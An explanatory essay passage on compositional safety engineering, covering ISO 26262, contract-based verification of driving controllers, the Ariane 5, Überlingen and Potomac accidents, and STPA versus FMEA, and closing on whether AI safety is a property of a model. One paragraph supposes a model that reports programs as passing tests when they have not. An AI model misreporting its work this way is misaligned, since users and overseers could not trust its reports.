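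The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, worked through this phase for a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane and identified five safety goals for the vehicle. One of its three methods was systems-theoretic process analysis, which Leveson developed, so engineers can use her approach to find hazards and still divide the resulting goals among components.

Engineers also assign each goal a safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The level depends on how badly the hazard could hurt people, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid harm. ISO 26262 lets engineers replace one level D requirement with two redundant level B requirements on separate components, if the components are sufficiently independent. Components that share a power supply, for example, could fail together.

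The standard covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. According to its vocabulary, ISO's *Road vehicles*, the standard excludes dangers such as fire and electric shock unless a malfunction of a safety-related system directly causes them. If a car hit a pedestrian while all its components worked as specified, as the warehouse robot's did, ISO 21448 would apply instead.

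### Parts designed before the car

Suppliers often can't wait for a car maker to finish its hazard analysis. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026) explains that ISO 26262 lets them develop a safety-related component before anyone fully knows the design it will go into. The standard calls such a component a "safety element out of context". ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, defines it as an element developed with assumptions of use instead of a particular context.

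Suppose a supplier makes a steering motor that detects its own faults within 0.2 seconds. The supplier assumes that another computer will cut the motor's power 0.1 seconds later, and that any car can tolerate a wrong steering force for 0.3 seconds. A car maker installs the motor in a light car with quick steering, which a wrong steering force can push out of its lane in 0.25 seconds. The motor still passes all its tests, but the car isn't safe, because the computer may cut the power too late to keep the car in its lane.

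The company that integrates the motor into the car therefore has to compare the supplier's assumptions with the actual vehicle. If they don't match, the company could limit the motor's force so that the car drifts more slowly, or ask the supplier for faster fault detection. The assumptions play the same role as the usage domain of an aircraft component. But the integrator can check only the assumptions the supplier wrote down, and a supplier who has never worked on light cars may not think to mention 0.3 seconds.

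### Tracing who affects a goal

A safety goal often concerns something that many components influence. Black and Koopman (2008), in *Indirect Control Path Analysis and Goal Coverage Strategies for Elaborating System Safety*, proposed a method for dividing such goals. The engineer first states the goal formally, then uses indirect control path analysis to identify which components affect it and how. A "goal coverage strategy" then guides the engineer in writing subgoals along those control paths. They tried the method on a lift with distributed control and on a semi-autonomous car.

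Suppose the goal is that a car never speeds up when an obstacle is less than 20 metres ahead. The engine and brakes control the car's acceleration directly. They take commands from an arbiter, a program that chooses between requests from the cruise control, the parking assistant and the collision-avoidance system. Those three systems depend on a radar. The radar never sends a command to the engine, but if it misses an obstacle, the cruise control may request more speed. The radar therefore affects the goal indirectly and may need a subgoal of its own.

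The engineer must also decide how the subgoals should cover the goal. The arbiter alone could be responsible for rejecting every request to speed up near an obstacle. Alternatively, the cruise control could have a subgoal never to make such a request, with the arbiter as a backup. In both cases, the goal still depends on the radar.

### Watching both levels at once

In *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, Black and Koopman went on to define composable and emergent behaviour mathematically. In the scheme as Rushby describes it, a system goal G is fully composable if it has subgoals G₁ to Gₙ such that

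G ⇔ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ.

Otherwise the goal is emergent, and the extra element X covers what the subgoals miss:

G ⇔ G₁ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ ∧ X.

Engineers can still decompose part of an emergent goal if the subgoals cover something useful.

X could include a conflict between two subsystems. CPS Workshop's *Safety Critical Design Process* (2011), notes from a meeting whose contributors included Koopman and engineers from Ford and General Motors, gives an example in which the car ahead speeds up to avoid a merging vehicle. Cruise control would speed up to follow the car ahead, while collision avoidance would slow down for the merging vehicle. Each system is safe separately. If their subgoals cover only the requests they make, no subgoal determines which request the car should follow. An engineer who notices this can make X smaller by giving the arbiter a subgoal to prioritize braking.

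Black and Koopman used indirect control path analysis to find goals for the key subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle. They then ran monitors on an implementation of the vehicle, checking the vehicle goals and the subsystem goals at the same time. Each moment in a run falls into one of four cases.

| Vehicle goal | Subsystem goals | What follows, if the monitors are accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Violated | At least one violated | The subsystem monitors detected the problem |
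| Violated | All met | The subgoals do not imply the vehicle goal |
| Met | At least one violated | The vehicle goal does not require that subgoal in every situation |
| Met | All met | Nothing about whether the subgoals cover the goal |

The paper's abstract reports that the subsystem monitors detected some violations of the vehicle goals and missed others, but it doesn't give counts. Even one miss shows that the subgoals did not fully compose the original goal, because it means the subgoals can be met while the goal is violated. Someone deciding whether to rely on subsystem monitors would also need to know what share of violations they catch.

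The abstract also reports that monitoring both levels identified some safety-related errors that people testing the vehicle might not perceive. For example, the cruise control might request a dangerous burst of speed for a tenth of a second and the arbiter might ignore it. A test driver would feel nothing, but the same request could cause a crash if the arbiter accepted it. *Leveraging Contracts ... in Automated Driving Systems* describes a similar benefit from monitoring an automated driving system against contracts. The monitors located the faulty component when there was a crash, and also found component failures that could have led to a crash but did not.

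### Proving that controllers stay within a safe set

Monitoring checks only the runs that happen. In *Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers*, Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead tried to cover every situation in a mathematical model of driving. Their method, CoCoSaFe, examines the program code of two subsystems. Adaptive cruise control sets the controlled car's acceleration to keep a distance from the car ahead, and lane keeping sets the curvature of the controlled car's path.

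The subsystems affect each other, because a car that takes a bend too fast slides out of its lane however well it steers. While working out the contracts between them, the researchers therefore added a requirement to their original list for the whole car:

v ≤ √(gμ/κ).

Here v is the car's speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and κ is the bend's curvature (1 divided by its radius). With their friction value of 0.8, a bend with a radius of 167 metres allows 130 km/h. The sharpest bend in the model, with a radius of 6.7 metres, allows only 26 km/h.

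The cruise control guarantees that the speed stays within this limit, assuming that lane keeping holds the curvature within its permitted range. Lane keeping guarantees that the vehicle stays near the centre of the lane, assuming that the cruise control holds the speed within its range. A fixed speed limit for all roads, like the heaters' fixed 7.5 A, would have to be 26 km/h, so the researchers instead made the limit depend on the curvature.

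This works well only if the car learns about a bend early enough to slow down. A car braking from 100 km/h at 4 m/s², the strongest braking in the model, needs about 90 metres to slow to 26 km/h. Nenchev and colleagues acknowledge that without a preview of the road's curvature, the speed requirement will generally be stricter than necessary. They add that most advanced systems look several steps ahead, and explain how to extend the model to do the same.

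The next task was to find the states from which each subsystem can stay safe. For cruise control, a state consists of the car's speed v, the speed v_T of the car ahead and the gap h between them. If the two cars accelerate at a and a_T, then 0.2 seconds later, in metres and seconds,

new v = v + 0.2a,

new v_T = v_T + 0.2a_T, and

new h = h + 0.2(v_T − v) + 0.02(a_T − a).

The gap must be at least 5 metres and at least the distance the car covers in 0.8 seconds. A state can meet both conditions even when a collision can no longer be avoided. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10. The gap meets both conditions, but the faster car would need a gap of 50 metres to lose its extra speed in time, so it will hit the slower one. The "safe set" leaves out such states. From every state in the safe set, the controller has at least one permitted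 command that keeps the system in the set, whatever the car ahead does within its limits.

A bounded model checker then searches the controller's code for a state in the safe set from which the controller's actual command would take the car out of the set. If no such state exists, a car that starts in the set stays there after every step. The researchers prove that if suitable safe sets exist for every permitted curvature and speed, and both controllers pass their separate checks, the combined model meets all the requirements for the car.

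### Two proofs and five counterexamples

Nenchev and colleagues checked four cruise controllers and three lane-keeping controllers, all based on designs from earlier research.

| Subsystem | Controller | Lines of code | Result | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Proportional | 10 | Counterexample | 3.0 |
| Cruise control | Nonlinear | 15 | Counterexample | 5.1 |
| Cruise control | Model-predictive | 5,521 | Proved safe | 6.1 |
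| Cruise control | Neural network | 1,672 | Counterexample | 21.4 |
| Lane keeping | Proportional-integral | 8 | Counterexample | 2.5 |
| Lane keeping | Geometric | 12 | Counterexample | 4.9 |
| Lane keeping | Model-predictive | 1,521 | Proved safe | 7.8 |

The cruise controllers that failed braked too gently when the car ahead braked and the gap was already small. The lane-keeping controllers that failed turned too gently at fairly high speed when the car was pointing well away from the lane's direction. The geometric controller passed after the researchers doubled one of its settings, so a counterexample can help an engineer repair a design.

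The neural network was too complicated for the model checker, which hit its one-hour time limit, so the researchers divided the verification too. They ran the model checker on the surrounding code with a much smaller network in place of the real one, and tested the real network in two individual states. They used a specialised verifier for the network itself, which took one minute.

Both successful controllers are model-predictive, meaning they calculate the effects of possible commands a few steps ahead and choose the best one that stays within the limits. They use the same model of the car and the same limits as the proof, which probably helps explain why they passed. Nenchev and colleagues give a similar explanation. However, an error in the shared model could make the controller and the proof wrong in the same way. The cruise-control checks covered one pair of driver settings, a desired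 speed of 130 km/h and a following time of 1.8 seconds, so other settings would need separate checks.

### Roads and sensors in the proof

The proofs assume that the controllers always have complete and accurate information about their surroundings, and that the systems that carry out the controllers' commands, such as the brakes and steering, are stable. A radar that lost the car ahead in heavy spray would violate the first assumption. Nenchev and colleagues say that engineers can add some kinds of imperfect sensing to the model.

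The friction value of 0.8 is typical of a dry road. On ice, friction might be 0.1, which would lower the maximum safe speed on the same bend from 130 km/h to 46 km/h. A controller that kept to the original limit would meet its specification even if the car slid off the road.

The model also assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 2 m/s², although tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.8 can provide nearly 8 m/s². Suppose both cars are travelling at 108 km/h, 24 metres apart, the smallest gap the model allows at that speed. If the car ahead brakes as hard as its tyres allow and the car behind immediately brakes as hard as its controller permits, they collide about 3.5 seconds later at a closing speed of nearly 50 km/h. Another subsystem therefore has to handle emergency braking.

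The lane-keeping requirement in the case study was that the middle of the rear axle stay within 2 metres of the centre of the lane. A motorway lane is typically about 3.7 metres wide, so a car could meet this requirement with its middle over the line. The published result for the lane-keeping controller therefore does not show that a car stays in an ordinary lane, though an engineer could easily choose a smaller limit and repeat the check.

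### Coverage, compliance and missing hazards

Black and Koopman's monitors can reveal that a set of subgoals fails to cover a vehicle goal, but no number of successful runs can prove that the subgoals are sufficient. CoCoSaFe can prove that its two contracts cover the listed requirements in the model, and that particular programs fulfil those contracts. It can't reveal a conflict with a third subsystem outside the model. If a car maker installed the two proved controllers alongside an emergency braking system, the proof would not establish which command should take priority.

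The two methods could be combined. Nenchev and colleagues suggest using the safe sets as monitors in a running vehicle. Engineers could also monitor the requirements for the whole car, as Black and Koopman did. If the car broke a requirement while both subsystems appeared to be within their safe sets, at least one assumption in the model or the monitors would be wrong. The engineers could then check the friction, the sensor readings and any commands from other subsystems.

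Neither method can detect a hazard that nobody listed. Suppose a car passes 20 centimetres from a cyclist while driving near the centre of its lane, at a permitted speed and far behind the car ahead. The car therefore meets every requirement in the CoCoSaFe model, and a monitor for those requirements would report no violation. The subsystem monitors would not detect the danger either, because engineers derived the subsystem goals from the same list.

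Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, divide driving into following a road, merging and crossing a junction, and use a separate control policy for each. They prove that a car that drives safely in each kind of situation also drives safely throughout a journey, given some conditions on how one situation changes into the next. They treat separately the question of whether the policies are sufficient for all circumstances, which they call completeness. Their answer relies on an analysis of the situations a car can meet. It assumes that a separate module handles perception correctly and that other road users obey the traffic rules, so it does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

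Koopman (2024) asks in a set of slides what happens if nobody can know the environment fully. Engineers can at least monitor the assumptions they have identified. Aniculaesei points out in a thesis that monitors for a system's requirements cannot detect a false assumption about the environment if nobody stated it during design, and proposes writing such assumptions down and giving them their own monitors. For the cruise control, a monitor could warn that the road is too slippery or that the car ahead is braking too hard, because the model contains a number for each, but the model contains nothing about cyclists for a monitor to check.

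## Accidents without failed components, and whether analysts foresee them

Engineers often learn from an accident investigation that a hazard was missing from their list. Leveson's argument for emergence implies that some accidents will happen while every component meets its specification. Official reports on three famous accidents let us check how closely real cases fit that description.

### Ariane 5: a number too large for its place

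On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, an uncrewed rocket, veered off course about 37 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement for the main on-board computer. The rocket had two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that the computer could switch to the second if the first failed.

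The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and then kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart a countdown after a short hold without realigning the unit, which would take 45 minutes or more. The team used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it. The Board presumes that engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

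The routine calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit to respond to any such error by reporting the failure, recording it and shutting down the processor. The backup unit shut down first, and the active unit followed within a fraction of a second. The active unit also sent diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned sharply into the airflow, and its boosters began to tear away, which triggered the self-destruct system.

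Two assumptions were false. The first was that the number would stay small. Engineers had examined every conversion in the program and found seven variables that could cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three unprotected to keep the processor's workload below 80%, believing that those three were either physically limited or had a large margin. That belief was wrong for the horizontal number on Ariane 5, and the project partners had agreed to leave the new rocket's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The second assumption was that errors come from random hardware faults. Shutting down a faulty unit and relying on its twin is sensible for such faults, but here the twin was exposed to the same error because it was running the same program on the same flight.

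The Ariane 5 inquiry board says the supplier "was only following the specification given to it", and that two healthy units switched themselves off. It also calls the underlying mistake a software design error. The accident therefore had no failed component only if failing means departing from a specification.

A bench test of one unit with simulated signals from an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the problem, but nobody ran one because the specification did not mention the trajectory. Simulations of the whole flight control system could also have caught it, but the engineers replaced the two real units with software models. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that tests of the unit on its own, or its record on Ariane 4, had shown that it suited the new rocket. The Board also wanted suppliers to declare the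 operating limits of every mission-critical device, which amounts to writing down the assumptions in the device's contract.

### Überlingen: two sets of instructions

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that warns crews about nearby traffic and, if the danger grows, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. German accident investigators reconstructed the last two minutes in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

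| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | An alarm warns a controller in Karlsruhe, who tries to phone Zurich but cannot get through |
| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio, but the Zurich controller does not notice |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

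All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had obeyed TCAS, and the Tupolev's crew had obeyed the controller.

Either set of instructions alone might have prevented the collision. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have been about 1,100 feet below it when their paths crossed. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. The two heaters followed the same pattern. It is safe for the Boeing to stay level while the Tupolev descends, or to descend while the Tupolev climbs, but mixing these combinations can make both aircraft descend.

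TCAS can only coordinate two aircraft if both crews follow it, but BFU found that international regulations, manufacturers' instructions and operators' manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual was worded as if air traffic control had the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although the rules also prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS instruction. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised because only the crews received its instructions.

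The investigators found no technical defect in either aircraft and no sign that TCAS had malfunctioned, but other parts of the system did fail. The controller noticed the conflict too late to maintain the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew broke the rule against acting contrary to TCAS instructions. Maintenance work had cut off the main telephone lines in Zurich, and the backup telephone had a defect. The same work had disabled the visual conflict warning on the controller's screen without his knowledge. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The controller was also covering two workstations while a colleague rested, an arrangement that managers had tolerated for years.

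Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller contradicts it, unless following it would be too dangerous. This rule applies to one kind of component, the crew, and forbids them to descend when TCAS instructs them to climb. Studying only the crew or only TCAS could not have shown that the rule was needed.

### Washington: tolerances larger than the gap

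On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a published route along the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. That route crossed the approach path to the airliner's runway. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter at 200 feet over the eastern shoreline would have been only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach, and closer if it flew farther out over the river.

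Errors in an altimeter can add up to more than 100 feet while each stays within its permitted tolerance. Army and civil standards also allow pilots to stray up to 100 feet from their intended altitude. Either deviation can exceed the 75-foot gap, though neither matters much at 5,000 feet. The NTSB concluded that the helicopter's crew probably saw an altitude reading about 100 feet too low. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, so the crew's instruments may have shown about 180 feet, which is under the limit.

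Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed believed that staying at or below the route's altitude kept them clear of airliners. The FAA had not designed the route to do that. Controllers relied instead on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. When controllers could not use this method, they had to keep the aircraft at least 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart, which would often have meant holding helicopters or sending airliners around for another approach.

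The airliner was hard to see that night. Its lights were among those of the city and several other aircraft, and because the two aircraft were on a collision course, it barely moved across the helicopter crew's view. Seventeen seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but one of the helicopter's pilots had pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind". The airliner's TCAS worked as designed. It announced nearby traffic 19 seconds before the collision and withheld instructions to climb or descend because the altitude was so low.

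The NTSB found both aircraft airworthy, but people had broken rules. The helicopter was above its maximum permitted altitude. Its instructor pilot had reported seeing the airliner without positively identifying it, and the controller had not given either crew the required safety alert. The FAA could not document the required yearly reviews of the helicopter routes. The helicopter's transponder also had two faults. Incorrect settings stopped it from broadcasting the helicopter's position, and a bad solder joint made it transmit the wrong identifying address. The NTSB concluded that neither fault contributed to the accident.

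If the helicopter had flown at exactly 200 feet, it might have passed underneath, but with less than 80 feet to spare. The route was dangerous even for crews who followed the rules, and the altimeter errors and the missed sighting removed that small margin.

### What the three cases leave out

Of the three, only Ariane 5 comes close to an accident in which every component met its specification. In the other two, failures by people and equipment contributed to the accidents. They fit Bishop's objection that unreliable components can also make a system unsafe, even though a good design can reduce the risk. At Überlingen, for example, a working telephone might have given the controller a two-minute warning.

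In the same mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones had asked how strongly reliability and safety are correlated. He was sure the correlation was not 100% and doubted it was zero, but wanted to know whether it was nearer 50% or 25%. Accident reports cannot provide that figure, partly because of how people choose them. Ladkin (2022), in *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties*, asked fellow safety engineers for examples for a guidance document on complex systems. This is a good way to illustrate an idea, but a collection made this way will contain few accidents caused by a simple component failure, such as a cracked pipe.

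Even in a complete list of accidents, the proportion caused by interactions between working components could mislead. Suppose an industry has 80 accidents a decade from failed components and 20 from interactions. Its engineers then improve the components and reduce the 80 to 10. Interactions now cause two-thirds of all accidents instead of a fifth, although they still cause 20 a decade. A high proportion of interaction accidents may therefore mean that component-based methods have worked well on the failures they were designed for.

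Hindsight also makes it hard to judge whether analysts could have foreseen an accident. Between January 2018 and February 2025, airplanes and helicopters on the routes near the airport in Washington came within 500 feet of each other 348 times. It is easy to see these encounters as warnings after the collision, but someone reading the same figures beforehand could have concluded that visual separation had worked every time.

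Part of this problem doesn't apply to the faults that Lutz studied in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, because engineers recorded them during testing, before anyone knew what they might cause in flight. All but 3 of the 197 serious ones were in specifications rather than code. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Lutz traces the safety-related errors mainly to differences between the written requirements and what the system needed, and to developers' misunderstandings of how the software connected with the rest of the system.

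These figures are strong evidence that correct code can leave serious problems unsolved, but they don't show that programmers rarely made dangerous mistakes. Engineers found the faults during integration and system testing, after programmers had tested their own modules and removed many coding errors. Mistakes in specifications are more likely to survive that earlier testing, because code that follows a wrong specification will pass a test based on it. Lutz also counted faults rather than accidents, so the ratio doesn't measure how often either kind of fault would have destroyed a spacecraft.

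### Did the earlier analyses miss these accidents?

Critics of component-based analysis are usually referring to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees. In FMEA, an engineer lists the ways each component could fail and works out how each failure would affect the system. A fault tree starts from the hazard instead and works down to its possible causes, but both methods encourage analysts to look for failures. In *Safety-III*, Leveson writes that standard safety engineering explains hazards as linear chains of failure events, whereas her approach explains them as inadequate control.

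The accidents do not fit this contrast neatly. In two cases, analysts found the dangerous part but relied on a false belief about its surroundings. The Ariane engineers analysed one component's code and found the exact conversion that later failed, but dismissed it because they were thinking about the wrong trajectory. Ladkin mentions a similar case, the Boeing 737 MAX. Its hazard analysts considered a fault that would make the automatic trim system, MCAS, keep pushing the nose down, but they assumed that the pilots could cut the power to the trim system and adjust the trim by hand. Adjusting it by hand was almost impossible under strong aerodynamic forces. Engineers had known about this difficulty since the 1960s, but later designers seem to have overlooked it.

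In Washington, a group of tower staff did foresee the danger. They proposed moving the helicopter route and marking likely conflict points on the chart, but the FAA rejected both proposals. Investigators examined 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of the route and found that about half had exceeded its altitude limit at some point. The Army did not know this because it had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. A better method of hazard analysis might have put the risk in an official document sooner, but somebody with authority over the route would still have had to act on it.

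### How STPA works

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), Leveson's method, which NHTSA used on a lane-centring system, is meant to find hazards that arise from interactions as well as from failures. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), by Leveson and John Thomas, describes four steps. Überlingen is a convenient example.

The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a mid-air collision, and the hazard is that two aircraft come closer than the required separation. Reversing the hazard gives the constraint that the whole system must always keep aircraft at least that far apart.

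The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions to whom and what information comes back. The controller directs both crews by radio and watches the aircraft on radar. TCAS also directs both crews, and the crews fly the aircraft. In the diagram, two arrows for altitude instructions point to each crew, but no arrow runs from TCAS to the controller, who learns of its advice only if a crew reports it.

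In the third step, the analyst considers four ways in which each control action could create a hazard, and the Tupolev's descent could create one in all four ways.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The crew stays level while another aircraft approaches at the same altitude |
| Somebody takes it when it is dangerous | The crew descends while the other aircraft is also descending |
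| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew starts to descend too late to pass underneath |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The crew descends past its assigned altitude, towards a third aircraft |

The analyst reverses each of these to get a constraint on the component that takes the action, such as "the crew must not descend when TCAS says to climb".

The last step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. The crew might descend because the controller told them to, and the controller might not have known that TCAS was about to send the other aircraft down. Often somebody misunderstands the situation, which can happen when information arrives late or not at all. This step also covers component failures, since a broken radio or telephone can leave a controller uninformed.

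So STPA ends with requirements on components, as the other methods of dividing up a safety goal do, but it finds them differently. An analyst using FMEA on the Ariane unit might list "processor stops" as a failure and note that the backup would take over. An analyst using STPA would treat the shutdown as a control action and ask when it could be dangerous. An obvious answer is "in flight, when the other unit has already shut down", which the analyst could reach without knowing about the oversized number. The Ariane engineers might still have dismissed this as too improbable, because they expected only random failures.

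The right diagram is easy to draw after an accident, so this example does not show that an analyst would have drawn it in 2001. STPA works best on influences that are instructions or feedback. A tyre fragment that pierces a fuel tank is neither, so an analyst would need some other reason to think of it. The four steps produce constraints for each component but do not include a proof that the constraints together keep the whole system safe. An engineer who needs that proof has to use something like the contract theorems.

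### Comparing the methods

If component-based analysis misses interaction hazards, the difference should show up when people apply several methods to the same system.

Leveson has described one such comparison, by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry. Experts in fault trees, FMEA, STPA and other methods each analysed the same nuclear plant design. They were not told that an accident had already happened in a plant of this design, which was a good precaution against hindsight. By her account, only STPA identified a way for that accident to happen. But Leveson invented STPA, and the comparison involved a single accident. Different people also used each method, so the result may partly reflect their individual skill.

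In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 bachelor's and master's students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to three systems: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, with no statistically significant differences. The methods did differ significantly in effectiveness and efficiency. STPA led to a wider range of software safety requirements but took these inexperienced analysts longer.

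This evidence supports using STPA for software, with some reservations. Counting requirements favors methods that produce many, whether or not each one would prevent an accident. Part of STPA's advantage might also come from the extra time, so a fairer test would give every group the same number of hours. Testing students can show how a method performs for beginners, but an engineer with twenty years of experience may notice interactions that an FMEA table doesn't require them to consider.

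*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019), a case study, had a less dramatic result. It compared the two methods on a forward collision avoidance system, which brakes a car when it is about to hit something. The researchers sorted the hazards into four kinds.

| Kind of hazard | Which method found more |
|---|---|
| Component failure | FMEA |
| Software error | STPA |
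| Interaction between components | STPA, by a small margin |
| Error in the system as a whole | FMEA, by a small margin |

Both methods found hazards of every kind, and the researchers concluded that the results were similar overall. If FMEA could not detect interactions, it should have found few or none here. But the study covered only one system, and Sulaman had led the earlier study that supplied the STPA results. Knowledge from that analysis could have helped with the FMEA, making the two methods look more alike than if separate teams had applied them.

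The comparisons suggest that STPA is better at finding problems with software and control, while FMEA is better at finding ways parts can break. An organisation that used only one would probably miss hazards that the other could have found. This conclusion is weaker than the one critics of component-based analysis sometimes draw.

Engineers who use both FMEA and STPA may still miss some hazards. Suppose FMEA finds 40 hazards in a system and STPA finds 50, with 30 on both lists, so that engineers know of 60 in total. They can estimate how many they missed from the overlap, the way ecologists estimate animal populations. STPA found 30 of FMEA's 40 hazards, or three-quarters. If STPA also found three-quarters of all the hazards, its 50 imply a total of about 67, which leaves about 7 undiscovered.

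That estimate assumes that a hazard that is hard to find with one method is no harder than average to find with the other. Eckhardt and Lee's work on programs that fail together is a reason to doubt this. If the system had 20 more hazards that depended on a fact unknown to both teams, such as a new rocket's trajectory, neither team would list them, and the estimate would still be 67.

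## Safety of systems built from AI models and agents

On 9 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes Fable as the company's most capable model for technical work.

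Anthropic had done something similar in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, the two shared a base model, but Mythos 5 lacked Fable's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity and was available only to a small group of partners. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered its Mythos model too disruptive to release publicly with any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 along with Providing Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 as "a Mythos-class model made safe for general use".

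It is unclear what became safe, because the answer depends on what we count as part of the system, as with the gun in the desert and the shopping mall. If "the model" means the underlying network, Fable and Mythos must be either both safe or both unsafe, because they contain the same network. If it means the network together with its safeguards, Fable can be safe for the public while Mythos is not. But Anthropic also considers Mythos acceptable for approved organisations, so safety depends on the users as well. A hospital's security team could use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in the hospital's network, while a criminal could use the same findings to break in.

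### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle a safety question by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a malicious attachment or website. The email may look like an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the attachment or website, which the criminal need not show to the model. To guarantee that a model never helps a phisher, its developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

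Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about disinformation. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of real news stories and then add a misleading context. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media had about 50 times the impact of false ones. A model that refused every request to write something false would therefore still be useful to the propagandist.

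They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. A company that hosts a model can also examine all of an account's requests, perhaps hundreds, which gives it much more evidence than a model has when judging one request at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit this argument mainly to misuse and say that it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. It also has exceptions within misuse. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. When a user requests an intimate picture of an adult, the model has no way to check whether that person consented, but many developers make their models refuse all such requests anyway. This is practical because a model that refuses them is still useful, much more so than one that refuses to write emails. Whether a rule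 inside the model is practical therefore depends partly on how many legitimate requests it would block.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or its deployment, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so the disagreement is mostly about how many there are.

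A stronger reason to study the model is that its dispositions carry over to every deployment. Suppose a model tends to report that a program has passed its tests when it has not. Every product that uses the model to write software starts with this problem. The harm depends on the system, since a false report might waste an afternoon if the program runs a hobbyist's website but could kill someone if it controls a car's brakes. But developers can look for the tendency in the model and correct it once, instead of leaving each customer to work around it.

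A developer measuring a model's dispositions still has to give it particular instructions and tools, and the model may behave differently with others, just as the heater stayed below 7.5 A when tested alone but not beside a second heater. A model can have better or worse dispositions, but a test in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in a very different one.

### Lessons from earlier disasters

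*Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, similarly argues that good results on tests of a model's fairness, alignment or robustness are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety. The title refers to "area under the curve", a common score for predictive models, and to Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

A component's good record in one system is not sufficient evidence that it will be safe in another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's successful performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. But the 737 MAX version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots about the differences. An AI company would make the same mistake if it argued that a model could safely manage a hospital's prescriptions because it had a good record as a writing assistant.

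In another case, a program helped healthcare providers in the United States choose patients for extra care, using the cost of patients' healthcare as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients there spend far less on healthcare than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. Testing how well the program predicted costs would not have exposed the problem, because the false assumption was about the relationship between cost and illness. In Jackson's scheme, the error was in E, the facts about the environment.

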